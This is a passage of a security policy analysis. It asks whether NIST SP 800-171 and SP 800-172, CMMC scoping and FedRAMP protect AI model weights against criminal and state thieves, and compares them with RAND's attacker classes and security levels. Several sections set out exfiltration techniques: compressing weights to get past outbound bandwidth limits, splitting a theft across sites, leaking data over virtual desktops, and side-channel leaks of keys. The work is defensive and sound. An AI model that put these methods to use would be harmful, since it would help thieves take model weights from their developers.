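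The Board lists several missing defences, including automatic replacement of keys, separate keys for each customer, and a database of issued tokens that would expose a forged one. Each was already in use at one or more major providers. Google had rebuilt its identity system after Chinese intruders broke into it in 2009, in a campaign that Google has since linked to Storm-0558. The case the Board reviewed involves only one company, but in it a state-backed group defeated a large provider through weaknesses that its competitors had already dealt with.

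The customers could have done very little to prevent the intrusion. Even if the Commerce Department had met every requirement in SP 800-172 on its own computers, the forged tokens would still have worked. The enhanced requirements could have helped only with detection. The State Department's operations centre and its search for unusual behaviour closely resemble measures in SP 800-172, but even so, the State Department could detect the group only because it had paid for the log.

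### AI developers in rented data centres

Many AI developers train and run their models on rented machines, so their weights depend on the provider's security as well as their own. No FedRAMP rule applies to weights that a company makes for its own business, because they aren't CUI. A developer that adopts NIST's standards voluntarily may not notice that the FedRAMP requirement is missing, since it comes from the defense contract clause, not SP 800-171. Revision 3 does tell a company to impose security requirements on outside providers, but leaves a blank for what they are. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it meets both SP 800-171 and SP 800-172 while storing its weights with a provider that nobody has assessed to a similar standard.

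Defense contractors have a milder version of the same problem. The clause specifies FedRAMP Moderate whether or not the contract includes the enhanced requirements. If an agency wants a more secure cloud for a critical program, it has to ask for one separately.

FedRAMP authorises individual cloud services, each with a defined boundary. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have all held authorisations for years, but a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, is covered only if its service and location are inside the boundary that the assessor examined. A provider that builds a cluster for one private developer has little commercial reason to include it in the boundary, because no federal agency will use it. The same limit applies to companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, so their customers should look up the exact service in FedRAMP's public marketplace, not just the company's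 name.

Even a covered cluster could be open to an attack like the one in 2023. A thief who can forge the provider's tokens may be able to download the weights as an authorised engineer would. The Board notes that the stolen key could have given access to other Microsoft cloud applications as well as email. Encrypting the weights would help if the developer kept the encryption keys out of the provider's login system, although the machines must still decrypt the weights to use them.

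A developer should therefore ask its provider about the practices on the Board's list: how often it replaces signing keys, whether each customer has its own, and whether it would notice a token it had not issued. The developer also needs a log of every access to the weights, including by the provider's staff. The Board recommends that providers supply such logs for business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. A developer that rents thousands of GPUs can probably negotiate terms like these with a large cloud company, though a machine shop can't.

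## Can a training cluster be fenced off like a contractor's enclave?

A contractor that keeps its CUI in an enclave, a separate part of its network, has to apply SP 800-171 there and almost nowhere else. An AI developer that wanted to protect its weights to the same standard would probably try to do the same. A training cluster has few of the features that make an enclave cheap, but weights are easier to contain than a contractor's drawings because the files are so large.

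### What the requirements cover

Both NIST documents cover only the components that handle CUI and those that protect them. SP 800-171 lets a company limit the scope by isolating these components in a separate "security domain".

The separation can be logical or physical. With logical separation, the machines are connected, but a control such as a firewall prevents data from passing between them. With physical separation, there is no connection, so someone has to carry data across by hand, for example on a USB drive.

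The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) requires a company to put each piece of equipment into one of five categories, which determine how closely an assessor examines it. The department's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) is stricter about two of these categories.

Suppose a manufacturer has 200 employees, each with a laptop. Most of them make bicycle parts, and 15 work on missile brackets. The company puts the bracket work on its own network, behind a firewall:

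| Category | Equipment in the example | Check at Level 2 | Check at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | The 15 employees' laptops, a file server, a printer | All 110 baseline requirements | All 24 enhanced requirements, and a limited check of the baseline |
| Security protection assets | The firewall, a server that collects logs | The baseline requirements relevant to their job | The relevant enhanced requirements, and a limited check of the baseline |
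| Contractor risk managed assets (able to handle CUI, but not meant to) | Two sales laptops on the same network | A review of the security plan, with a limited check if it raises doubts | The same as CUI assets |
| Specialized assets (hard to secure fully) | Four computer-controlled machine tools | A review of the security plan | The same as CUI assets, though another device, such as a firewall, may meet a requirement for them |
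| Out-of-scope assets | The other 183 laptops | None | None |

The enclave reduces the equipment in scope from 208 items to 25. For Level 3, the company could set up a smaller enclave inside this one, perhaps for the four engineers on the most sensitive contract.

The sales laptops show a weakness in Level 2. They can reach the drawings, and only company policy forbids the sales staff to open them. An intruder who takes over a laptop will ignore that policy. Level 3 removes this exception.

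Employees outside the enclave can still look at a drawing through a virtual desktop, where a computer inside the enclave opens the file and sends only a picture of the screen. An accountant's laptop stays out of scope if all it can do with CUI is receive that picture and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. However, an intruder on the laptop could record whatever the accountant looks at.

In the September 2025 draft of SP 800-172, Ross and Pillitteri address part of this problem by suggesting that agencies also apply the enhanced requirements to components that provide a "direct attack path" into the enclave, for instance because a machine inside trusts them. The CMMC categories have no equivalent. They are based mainly on where the information can go, while an intruder is also interested in which machines can send commands to the ones that hold it.

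### Where an AI developer keeps its weights

The manufacturer's drawings are on one server and a few laptops. An AI developer keeps its weights in more places and uses them for more kinds of work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping attacks by the most capable states, names four activities that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the finished model to answer requests), fine-tuning, and research into how the model works internally.

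A trillion-parameter model is too large for the memory of one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), so developers split the weights across many. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators and regularly saves checkpoints to storage. Other teams copy some of these checkpoints.

| System | What it holds | What makes it hard to fence off |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The current weights, split across thousands of accelerators | Researchers keep changing the code |
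| Checkpoint storage | Complete copies from many stages of training | Most of the other systems read from it |
| Research systems | Copies for fine-tuning and for studying the model | Researchers run new code directly on the weights |
| Evaluation systems | Sometimes a copy, often only a connection to the model | Several teams, and sometimes outsiders, need to use them |
| Inference fleets | Complete copies in several regions and clouds | They constantly send data to customers, often from another company's hardware |

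Inference is the most widely spread of these activities. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, describes it as running on rented accelerators, in shared data centres and at sites far apart. The paper treats inference as the easiest stage to protect with software, because a finished checkpoint stays unchanged through millions of requests. It leaves protecting training to future work.

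### Which features of an enclave carry over

The manufacturer's enclave is cheap because it has few users, stable software, little traffic and a single site. An AI developer has trouble meeting each of these conditions, though the difficulty varies between systems.

The number of users is the easiest thing to reduce. Hundreds of researchers may need to use a model, but very few need to copy its weights to another machine. A developer can give everyone else a connection that returns only the model's answers. This works less well for researchers studying the model's internals, who must read the weights or the calculations made with them.

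Stable software is harder to arrange. The manufacturer can approve its design program once and then install updates. A research team may change its training code several times a day, and that code runs on the machines that hold the weights. Under the CMMC rules, a researcher's laptop could be out of scope if she works through a virtual desktop. Yet an intruder on that laptop could add a few lines to her code, and the cluster would run them with full access to the weights. Ross and Pillitteri mention this kind of attack path, which researchers at an AI company use every day for their ordinary work.

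A fence around a training cluster only has to control the traffic that crosses it, not the enormous traffic inside, where accelerators constantly exchange results. A cluster on one site takes in a great deal of training data but needs to send out little apart from logs, test results and the occasional checkpoint, whereas an inference fleet has to send out answers all day.

A developer with several sites must fence off each one, and every site that holds a complete copy of the weights is a separate target. The developer would also have trouble keeping its assessment current. The Department of Defense requires a new CMMC assessment after a significant change to the boundary, such as an expansion of the network, but not when a company adds equipment inside the existing boundary under its existing security plan. The manufacturer might go years without a significant change to its boundary, but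 an AI developer that opens a data centre every few months might never have a current assessment of all its systems.

Many contractors can't tell which of their files are CUI, but an AI developer knows which files are its weights, or can easily find out, because there are few of them and they are far larger than nearly anything else it stores.

An enclave around a model's weights would leave out most of the ideas behind the model. RAND points out that insights about algorithms exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't gather them on one secure server as it can with weights. A thief can also steal them through a very low-bandwidth channel, such as a glance at somebody's screen.

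### Why size helps the defender

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it out of the building at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, while a one-gigabyte set of design documents takes 80 seconds.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 GB of design documents | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 125 GB |
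|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 minutes | 9 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 12 days |

A limit on outgoing data would do little to protect the manufacturer. Even at one megabit per second, which would make emailing a drawing to a customer painfully slow, a thief could take every document in an afternoon. A training cluster that had little to send out could operate under the same limit, and a thief would then need three months to take the model weights.

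The limit also works when other defences have failed, because it doesn't depend on recognising the intruder. If the developer enforces it in separate hardware, even an intruder who controls every server in the cluster can't raise it. Neither the baseline nor the September 2025 draft of SP 800-172 requires such a limit, although both cover monitoring and controlling outgoing traffic. The omission is understandable, since both documents were written mostly to protect drawings and records.

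Thiergart and colleagues build their design around a hardware limit, which they say works only if the model is much larger than everything the company legitimately needs to send out. A popular chatbot doesn't meet this condition. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is three terabytes a day, enough for three copies of the one-terabyte model. A thief who could use 5% of that capacity would need about a week to steal the model. If the chatbot also sent images and video, the theft would be much faster.

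A limit on outgoing data is most useful around checkpoint storage, training clusters and research systems. For inference, the developer can set a smaller limit on each server and examine the outgoing data more closely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that rechecks a random sample of the model's answers for signs of hidden data. This server needs to send out little more than the results of its checks, so the developer can limit its connection very tightly.

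### How a thief could get around the limit

The last column of the table shows the effect of compression. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could make weights 16 times smaller with little loss of quality, and perhaps as much as 100 times smaller, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. Ordinary compression for running a model shrinks the weights less because the result has to be usable at once, whereas a thief can spend some time retraining the model afterwards.

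The 16-fold figure is relative to weights stored at two bytes each, so it corresponds to about eightfold compression for the one-byte model in the table. It also comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a standard test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The case for 100-fold compression is based on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, not on full tests of how well the compressed models work. Even so, a developer would be unwise to set its limit by assuming that a thief must take the whole terabyte.

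A patient thief can also wait. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2% daily chance, a 93-day theft succeeds 15% of the time and a 12-day theft 78% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume that a careful attacker can keep the daily chance down to 0.1%, which would let the 93-day theft succeed 91% of the time. Both values of *p* are guesses, but the calculation shows that a limit mostly gives monitoring more time to detect the theft. The intruders who took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor in 2018 kept copying for about two months, so a theft of this length is realistic for a state.

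Storing the model at several sites makes the problem worse. If five sites hold the same model and each limits outbound traffic to one megabit per second, a thief with access to all five can take a different fifth from each and copy the whole model in about 19 days. The developer therefore has to divide the total outbound rate it can tolerate among its sites.

The virtual desktops that CMMC treats leniently also send data out. At five megabits per second, the rate Brown and colleagues assume for high-definition video, one session could in theory carry a terabyte in under three weeks. The danger for drawings is that someone records a few screens, but a developer protecting weights has to count all of its researchers' sessions towards the limit on outbound data.

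Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Tight limits may increase this risk, because staff then have to move large files on physical media for legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues require those media to be encrypted, and at least two authorised people to be present in any room with equipment that can access the weights.

If a theft succeeds, a hidden mark in the weights may help trace it. Brown and colleagues embedded a code for the time and place of each copy, so that a developer with many copies could identify the leaked one. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Their attempt to make weights harder to compress raised the compressed size by only 3% to 10%.

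### What developers have deployed and proposed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing data among the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, calls the limits preliminary. The company could then block suspicious traffic when it noticed an unusual volume, and it expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights before being detected. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data left its internal systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

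Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights, which is a form of dual authorization. The rule suits unusual actions, such as copying a checkpoint to a new location. A training job reads the weights continuously, so two people can't approve each read and have to approve the job and trust its code instead. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone.

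Another approach is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that other applications use the model only through a narrow, hardened interface. An evaluation team, for example, would query the model without holding a copy of it. The paper notes that an attacker can still use the model's answers to work out approximate weights or details of its design, or to train an imitation, and it suggests limits on use if these attacks prove practical.

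Confidential computing addresses a gap that ordinary encryption leaves: anyone who controls the machine while it is using the decrypted weights may be able to copy them. With confidential computing, the hardware keeps the decrypted data in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. It works roughly as follows:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and shows which software it has started, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This proof is called attestation.
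2. The developer's key server checks the proof and releases the decryption key only if the chip and its software are on the approved list.
3. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside the protected area and encrypts anything that leaves it.

This would be especially useful on rented machines, because the cloud provider's staff, or an intruder with the same privileges, could run the server without being able to read the weights. Unlike a bandwidth limit, it could protect a one-gigabyte file as well as a one-terabyte one.

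Current products fall short of that. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor for part of their isolation, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Commercial products are also not designed to resist physical attacks on the chip. And attestation proves only that approved software is running. If that software can write the weights to a file, or if an intruder can combine several approved operations to do the same, the hardware will not prevent it.

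A developer can't fix the chips itself, and it has few other suppliers. *CloakLM* puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92%. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in a future chip has to ask the chipmaker long before buying it.

### The cost to research

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes most clearly what fencing off training would involve. It places "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies one building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. It runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that don't need the weights take place in the larger network under looser rules.

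This restores most of the features of the manufacturer's enclave, but it slows researchers down. The draft describes the delays but doesn't estimate the lost time. As a rough illustration, if testing and signing took four hours, a researcher who now tries ten small changes in a working day could try two. Allowing quick experiments outside the enclave would recover some of the lost time, though not for people who study the weights themselves.

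The restrictions would hinder training across several sites more, because the enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other over a network and any data above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. They suggest, speculatively, that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, in which case the ban on network connections could be relaxed.

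For inference, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings with one-way data links, which companies could build with existing technology. RAND says that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI developers doesn't reach this level of protection, and lists the need to stay productive as one of the difficulties. A developer could start with the measures that slow research least: a tight boundary around checkpoint storage, two-person approval for new copies, and fewer copies overall. For its most valuable models, it could also add the rules on signed code.

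A network with no outside connections can't serve customers, so a developer that sells access to a model would have to put a copy of the weights on connected machines. A thief who wanted that model could then target those machines instead of the enclave. Complete isolation therefore makes most sense for models that a company uses only internally, including those it has not yet released.

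## Is the attacker in SP 800-172 as strong as a state that wants AI weights?

SP 800-172 uses one term, the advanced persistent threat (APT), for every serious intruder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) splits the same range into three classes: criminal syndicates and insiders, standard state operations, and the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. An operation in the last class may have 100 times the budget of a standard state operation. SP 800-172's enhanced requirements cover much of what RAND recommends for stopping standard state operations that attack through software, though less strictly, but far less of what it recommends against attacks through people, buildings or hardware.

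### RAND's five attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and RAND describes a typical operation for each:

| Class | People | Time | Budget (up to) | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
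| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

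OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have less money and hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems.

Each budget is for a single operation. Ten million dollars for 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries, so an OC4 operation has to rely on tools the state already owns. RAND warns defenders not to assume that an attack needing a $500,000 browser exploit must cost at least that much, because a state can use the same exploit against many targets.

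RAND thinks the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which fits this estimate. Even these states run only a handful of OC5 operations.

NIST's definition of an APT would fit both ten professionals who spend months on one company and an operation with 1,000 people. An agency that selects requirements "against the APT" therefore has to decide which of these attackers it is worried about.

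### The five security levels

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of what it adds | Outside standard it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor authentication, regular updates | CISA's model for "zero trust" networks |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys for sensitive actions | NIST's framework for secure software development |
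| SL3 | OC3 | Restricted ways to use the weights, an insider threat programme, decoys, two independent layers of security | SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | OC5 | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

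As the last column shows, RAND puts CMMC Level 3, which draws on the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, at the security level meant to stop syndicates and insiders, and it is only one item in the long list for that level. The 2026 edition is much broader, so a developer that met most of its requirements might deserve a higher place on RAND's scale, but RAND's report came out two years before that edition and could not consider it.

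RAND's scale is based on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its levels are not a complete standard, and it defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

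In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its 2026 design for secure inference data centres partly revises that view, but only for data centres that run finished models under tight restrictions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five attacker classes to the ideas behind models and lists 44 ways to steal those ideas.

### What states are known to have done

Several public cases involve secrets held by AI developers or chipmakers and either a state or people working for a state's benefit. None of the cases below involves a state stealing model weights.

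Some are confirmed thefts. In Operation Aurora, the 2009 Chinese campaign against Google, intruders used targeted phishing to reach trade secrets at several leading US companies, according to RAND. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that a group linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and had taken chip designs. NXP is not a major supplier of AI accelerators, but the case shows that such groups can stay inside a chip company's network for a long time.

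Other cases are attempted attacks. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI employees, and that the company's defences had kept the emails out of their work accounts.

Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, is harder to classify. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its model. RAND counts distillation as a way to steal a model's abilities, but the companies did not obtain the weights, and Anthropic did not accuse a government.

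Two notable models have leaked, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a state-sponsored attacker, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

The remaining evidence consists of warnings. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and congressional testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Both describe states' capabilities rather than actual attacks on AI developers. But the lack of a known state theft of weights is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

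The confirmed cases involved phishing and an employee with legitimate access, and a syndicate could use either. These cases are good evidence that developers should plan for OC3 and OC4. The argument for planning for OC5 depends more on the inference that a state would give weights top priority if it thought they were valuable enough.

### Which attacks need a state

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. Its experts scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed that the target was an average technology company at about SL1, and they counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. These are some of RAND's scores:

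| Route | Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Social engineering, such as phishing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unknown software flaws | Finding one such flaw and using it | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | A ready supply of them | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply-chain implants | Tampering with services or equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Insiders | Bribery | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
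| Physical entry | Getting past access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Signals leaking from hardware | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud provider | Secret material that undermines a login protocol | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Syndicates score 4 or 5 for phishing, bribery and tampering with suppliers, so a state has little advantage in these attacks. A state has a much larger advantage in planting employees, gaining physical access and stockpiling unknown flaws. RAND counts eight attack vectors in its text as feasible only for states, but at least nine in its table fit that description.

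The score for the cloud route may be too low. The group that forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud in 2023 used a stolen signing key, which is secret material of this kind. One success is consistent with a low score, because each score estimates the chance that a single operation will work. But the experts were also less certain about state attackers than about weaker ones.

### The requirements, route by route

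The next table compares the September 2025 draft of the current SP 800-172 (Ross and Pillitteri) with RAND's SL4 and SL5. Neither document makes this comparison, so the last column is this report's judgement.

| Route | Enhanced requirements | RAND's SL4 and SL5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Password managers; no unencrypted passwords stored in programs; two-person approval | Hardware login keys (from SL2); several people approve sensitive access; no way to recover a lost key (SL5) | Small at SL4, moderate at SL5 |
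| Unknown software flaws | Isolation; memory protection; a safe place to open suspicious files; layered defences | Four layers, and staff who can find unknown flaws themselves (SL4); eight layers (SL5) | Moderate at SL4, large at SL5 |
| Supply-chain implants | Warnings from suppliers; inspections; records of origin; protected firmware | Source-code audits of hardware (SL4); only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers (SL5) | Large |
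| Recruited or coerced insiders | Access agreements; citizenship checks; two-person approval | Advanced insider threat programme, integrity tests, vetting of investors (SL4); protection of key staff (SL5) | Large |
| Physical entry | Alarms and cameras; control of equipment entering and leaving; disabled ports | More guards, no personal devices near the weights (SL4); supervised access for everyone (SL5) | Large |
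| Signals leaking from hardware | No specific requirement | Protection from the simplest attacks (SL4); added noise and delays, constant response times (SL5) | Complete |
| Compromised cloud provider | Restrictions on systems the organisation doesn't own | Confidential computing, FedRAMP High (SL4); a completely isolated network (SL5) | Large |

Weak protection against **stolen credentials** is the least expensive gap to close. A password manager creates strong passwords, but an employee can still copy one into a fake login page. A hardware key checks the site's address and doesn't respond to a fake one. RAND expects such keys at SL2, two levels below the one meant for states, but the draft doesn't explicitly require them. Its rules on two-person approval and unusual account activity would limit what a thief could do with a stolen login.

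**Unknown software flaws.** The main difference is the number of barriers. The draft requires defence in depth (03.15.02E), but the agency or contractor decides which defences to use and where. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through two layers is 25%, through four about 6%, and through eight about 0.4%. For a stronger attacker with a 90% chance at each layer, those chances rise to 81%, 66% and 43%. Real layers share weaknesses, so the attacker's actual chances would be higher than these figures.

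The draft's protections against supply-chain implants are mostly checks on what suppliers deliver, while RAND's SL5 restricts who may be a supplier. Records of origin can expose a counterfeit chip, but not a genuine one that an intelligence service altered during design. However, few AI developers could meet RAND's standard, because they depend on a small number of chipmakers.

**Recruited or coerced insiders.** The newest edition, a draft, seems weaker here than the 2021 edition. The 2021 edition required enhanced screening of personnel, and protection of systems when damaging information emerged about somebody with access. The draft withdraws both requirements on the grounds that the baseline covers them. It adds signed access agreements and a check that staff meet citizenship rules set by the agency or the contractor. Neither is likely to stop a citizen who has accepted a bribe, and a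 strict citizenship rule would exclude many AI researchers.

Two-person approval is the draft's best protection against insiders, since a state would have to recruit both people or deceive the second. But it covers only listed actions. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights without a second person's approval can also copy them without it, unless the developer also restricts how she uses them. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

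**Physical entry.** Only two of the draft's 102 requirements are in the physical protection family. One covers alarms and cameras, and the other requires control over the types of equipment entering and leaving the building. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A guard with a list of approved servers and drives might not think to check a cable. The requirement to disable ports (03.13.13E) would help more if it covers the right machines.

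**Signals leaking from hardware.** Computers give off radio signals, and their power use and timing vary with the calculations they perform. An attacker who measures these effects may be able to work out secret data. These leaks are often slow, so they threaten encryption keys more than the weights themselves. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, whereas a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. A thief with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but a developer that relies on encryption to protect stolen or intercepted files has reason to worry about these leaks.

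**Compromised cloud provider.** The draft's requirement on outside systems (03.01.02E) covers leased equipment and subscription services, so it could apply to rented accelerators, but it leaves the restrictions blank. RAND's measures are stronger, mainly because they include confidential computing. They also include FedRAMP High, but that would not necessarily have stopped the forged tokens at Microsoft.

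### Why SP 800-172 stops short of SL5

Some of these gaps exist because SP 800-172 was written only for unclassified information. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The secrets that a foreign state would pursue with an OC5 operation are often classified. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information, so a developer that uses SP 800-172 to reach SL5 is relying on a document meant for less sensitive information.

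The draft lets contractors choose their own products and outside services, and most will buy what is on the market. In 2024, RAND doubted that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If RAND was right, a contractor could meet every enhanced requirement with good commercial products and still fail to stop such an attacker.

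The blanks in the draft weaken the comparison further. RAND specifies four layers at SL4, while the draft leaves them unspecified. RAND also advises companies to adapt its measures to their circumstances, but its levels start from a particular attacker, so a company can ask whether its choices would stop that attacker. SP 800-172 gives agencies much less help in judging this.

### How far a strict selection could go

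A defender of SP 800-172 could reply that this comparison is unfair, since it sets the minimum that the text permits against the most that RAND recommends. An agency could select every requirement and fill in the blanks with a state in mind. For model weights, it might specify:

- two-person approval (03.01.01E) for every new copy of the weights, and for changes to the code that reads them
- physical separation (03.13.16E) of the machines that store the weights
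- purpose-built devices (03.16.01E) for any connection to those machines
- four or eight layers of defence (03.15.02E), with different suppliers for successive layers (03.15.03E)
- monthly penetration tests (03.12.01E) by people with experience of intelligence agencies' methods

The reply is largely right about software. A selection like this could bring a developer close to SL4 protection against attacks that use stolen credentials or unknown flaws, and would make theft through a supplier harder. It would also be far stricter than anything the Defense Department has asked of its contractors.

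However, an agency can set strict values only for requirements that are in the draft, and the draft has none for an insider threat programme or for protection against leaking signals. SP 800-53, NIST's full catalogue, has controls for both, and an agency could add them to a contract, but that would go beyond SP 800-172. Filling in a blank with "eight layers" also doesn't ensure that the layers fail independently. RAND thought that some SL5 measures still needed development, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to implement them all.

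An AI developer that adopts SP 800-172 voluntarily must decide which attacker it wants to stop before it fills in the blanks in the requirements. It could use RAND's classes to do this. A developer planning for OC4 could check whether each value it chooses would hold against 100 people working for a year. For OC5, the value would have to hold against 1,000 people working for several years, and for some blanks there may be no product now on sale that is good enough.

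## Do the two tiers match criminal and nation-state threats to AI weights?

The two tiers match criminal and nation-state threats only loosely. SP 800-171 lacks several measures that at least one leading AI developer already uses against criminals, and SP 800-172 lacks several that a developer would need against a state. The two documents are more useful as layers, with every developer meeting SP 800-171 and adding SP 800-172, than as a way to sort models by whether criminals or states want them. Congress, NIST and a group of security specialists are preparing rules for AI systems, and none of them treats SP 800-172 as the highest level of protection.

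### The case for the two tiers

The best argument for SP 800-171 is that outsiders can already assess a developer against it. The requirements, assessment guides and assessors are all available, so an insurer or regulator that wanted evidence about a developer's security next year could ask for an assessment. By contrast, RAND says its own security levels are not a complete standard, and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers mainly the measures that take years to prepare.

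Without a shared list, each developer decides for itself what counts as good security. Earlier versions of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, listed the controls for each level of protection. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid, so for future models it now prefers that developers make a strong argument that their security is good enough. In version 3.4 (2026), it concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

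AI developers also divide attackers in much the way the two tiers seem to. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it described ASL-2's security measures as defences against opportunistic theft and ASL-3's as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. State attackers would fall under a higher level.

Cost is another reason for having tiers. A developer may hold dozens of models, and keeping a small, outdated one in a guarded building would waste money. Thiergart and colleagues let each company designate the "covered models" that need SL5 protection, much as an agency designates a critical program. Because the company also pays for the protection, it may designate too few models, but somebody has to choose unless every model gets maximum security.

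### What developers have promised

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the most detailed public example of a security level meant to stop criminals. To meet it under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The standard covered criminal groups and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance with new attack methods, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

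In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) than through theft. It also argued that insiders added little to the risk because few employees could steal the weights. The reasoning has a gap, because one employee who published the weights would give everybody a model without safeguards. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, so ASL-3 covers less than RAND's SL3 does.

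The measures themselves are nonetheless stricter than SP 800-171. Anthropic (2026) still hosts the non-binding plan for ASL-3 that it published in October 2024. The next table compares some of those measures, along with the limits on outgoing data that it introduced in 2025, with the nearest NIST requirements:

| ASL-3 measure | Nearest NIST requirement |
|---|---|
| Only approved software runs on staff computers | Baseline (3.4.8), which also accepts a list of blocked programs |
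| Computers that miss critical updates lose access | Enhanced (03.05.03E) |
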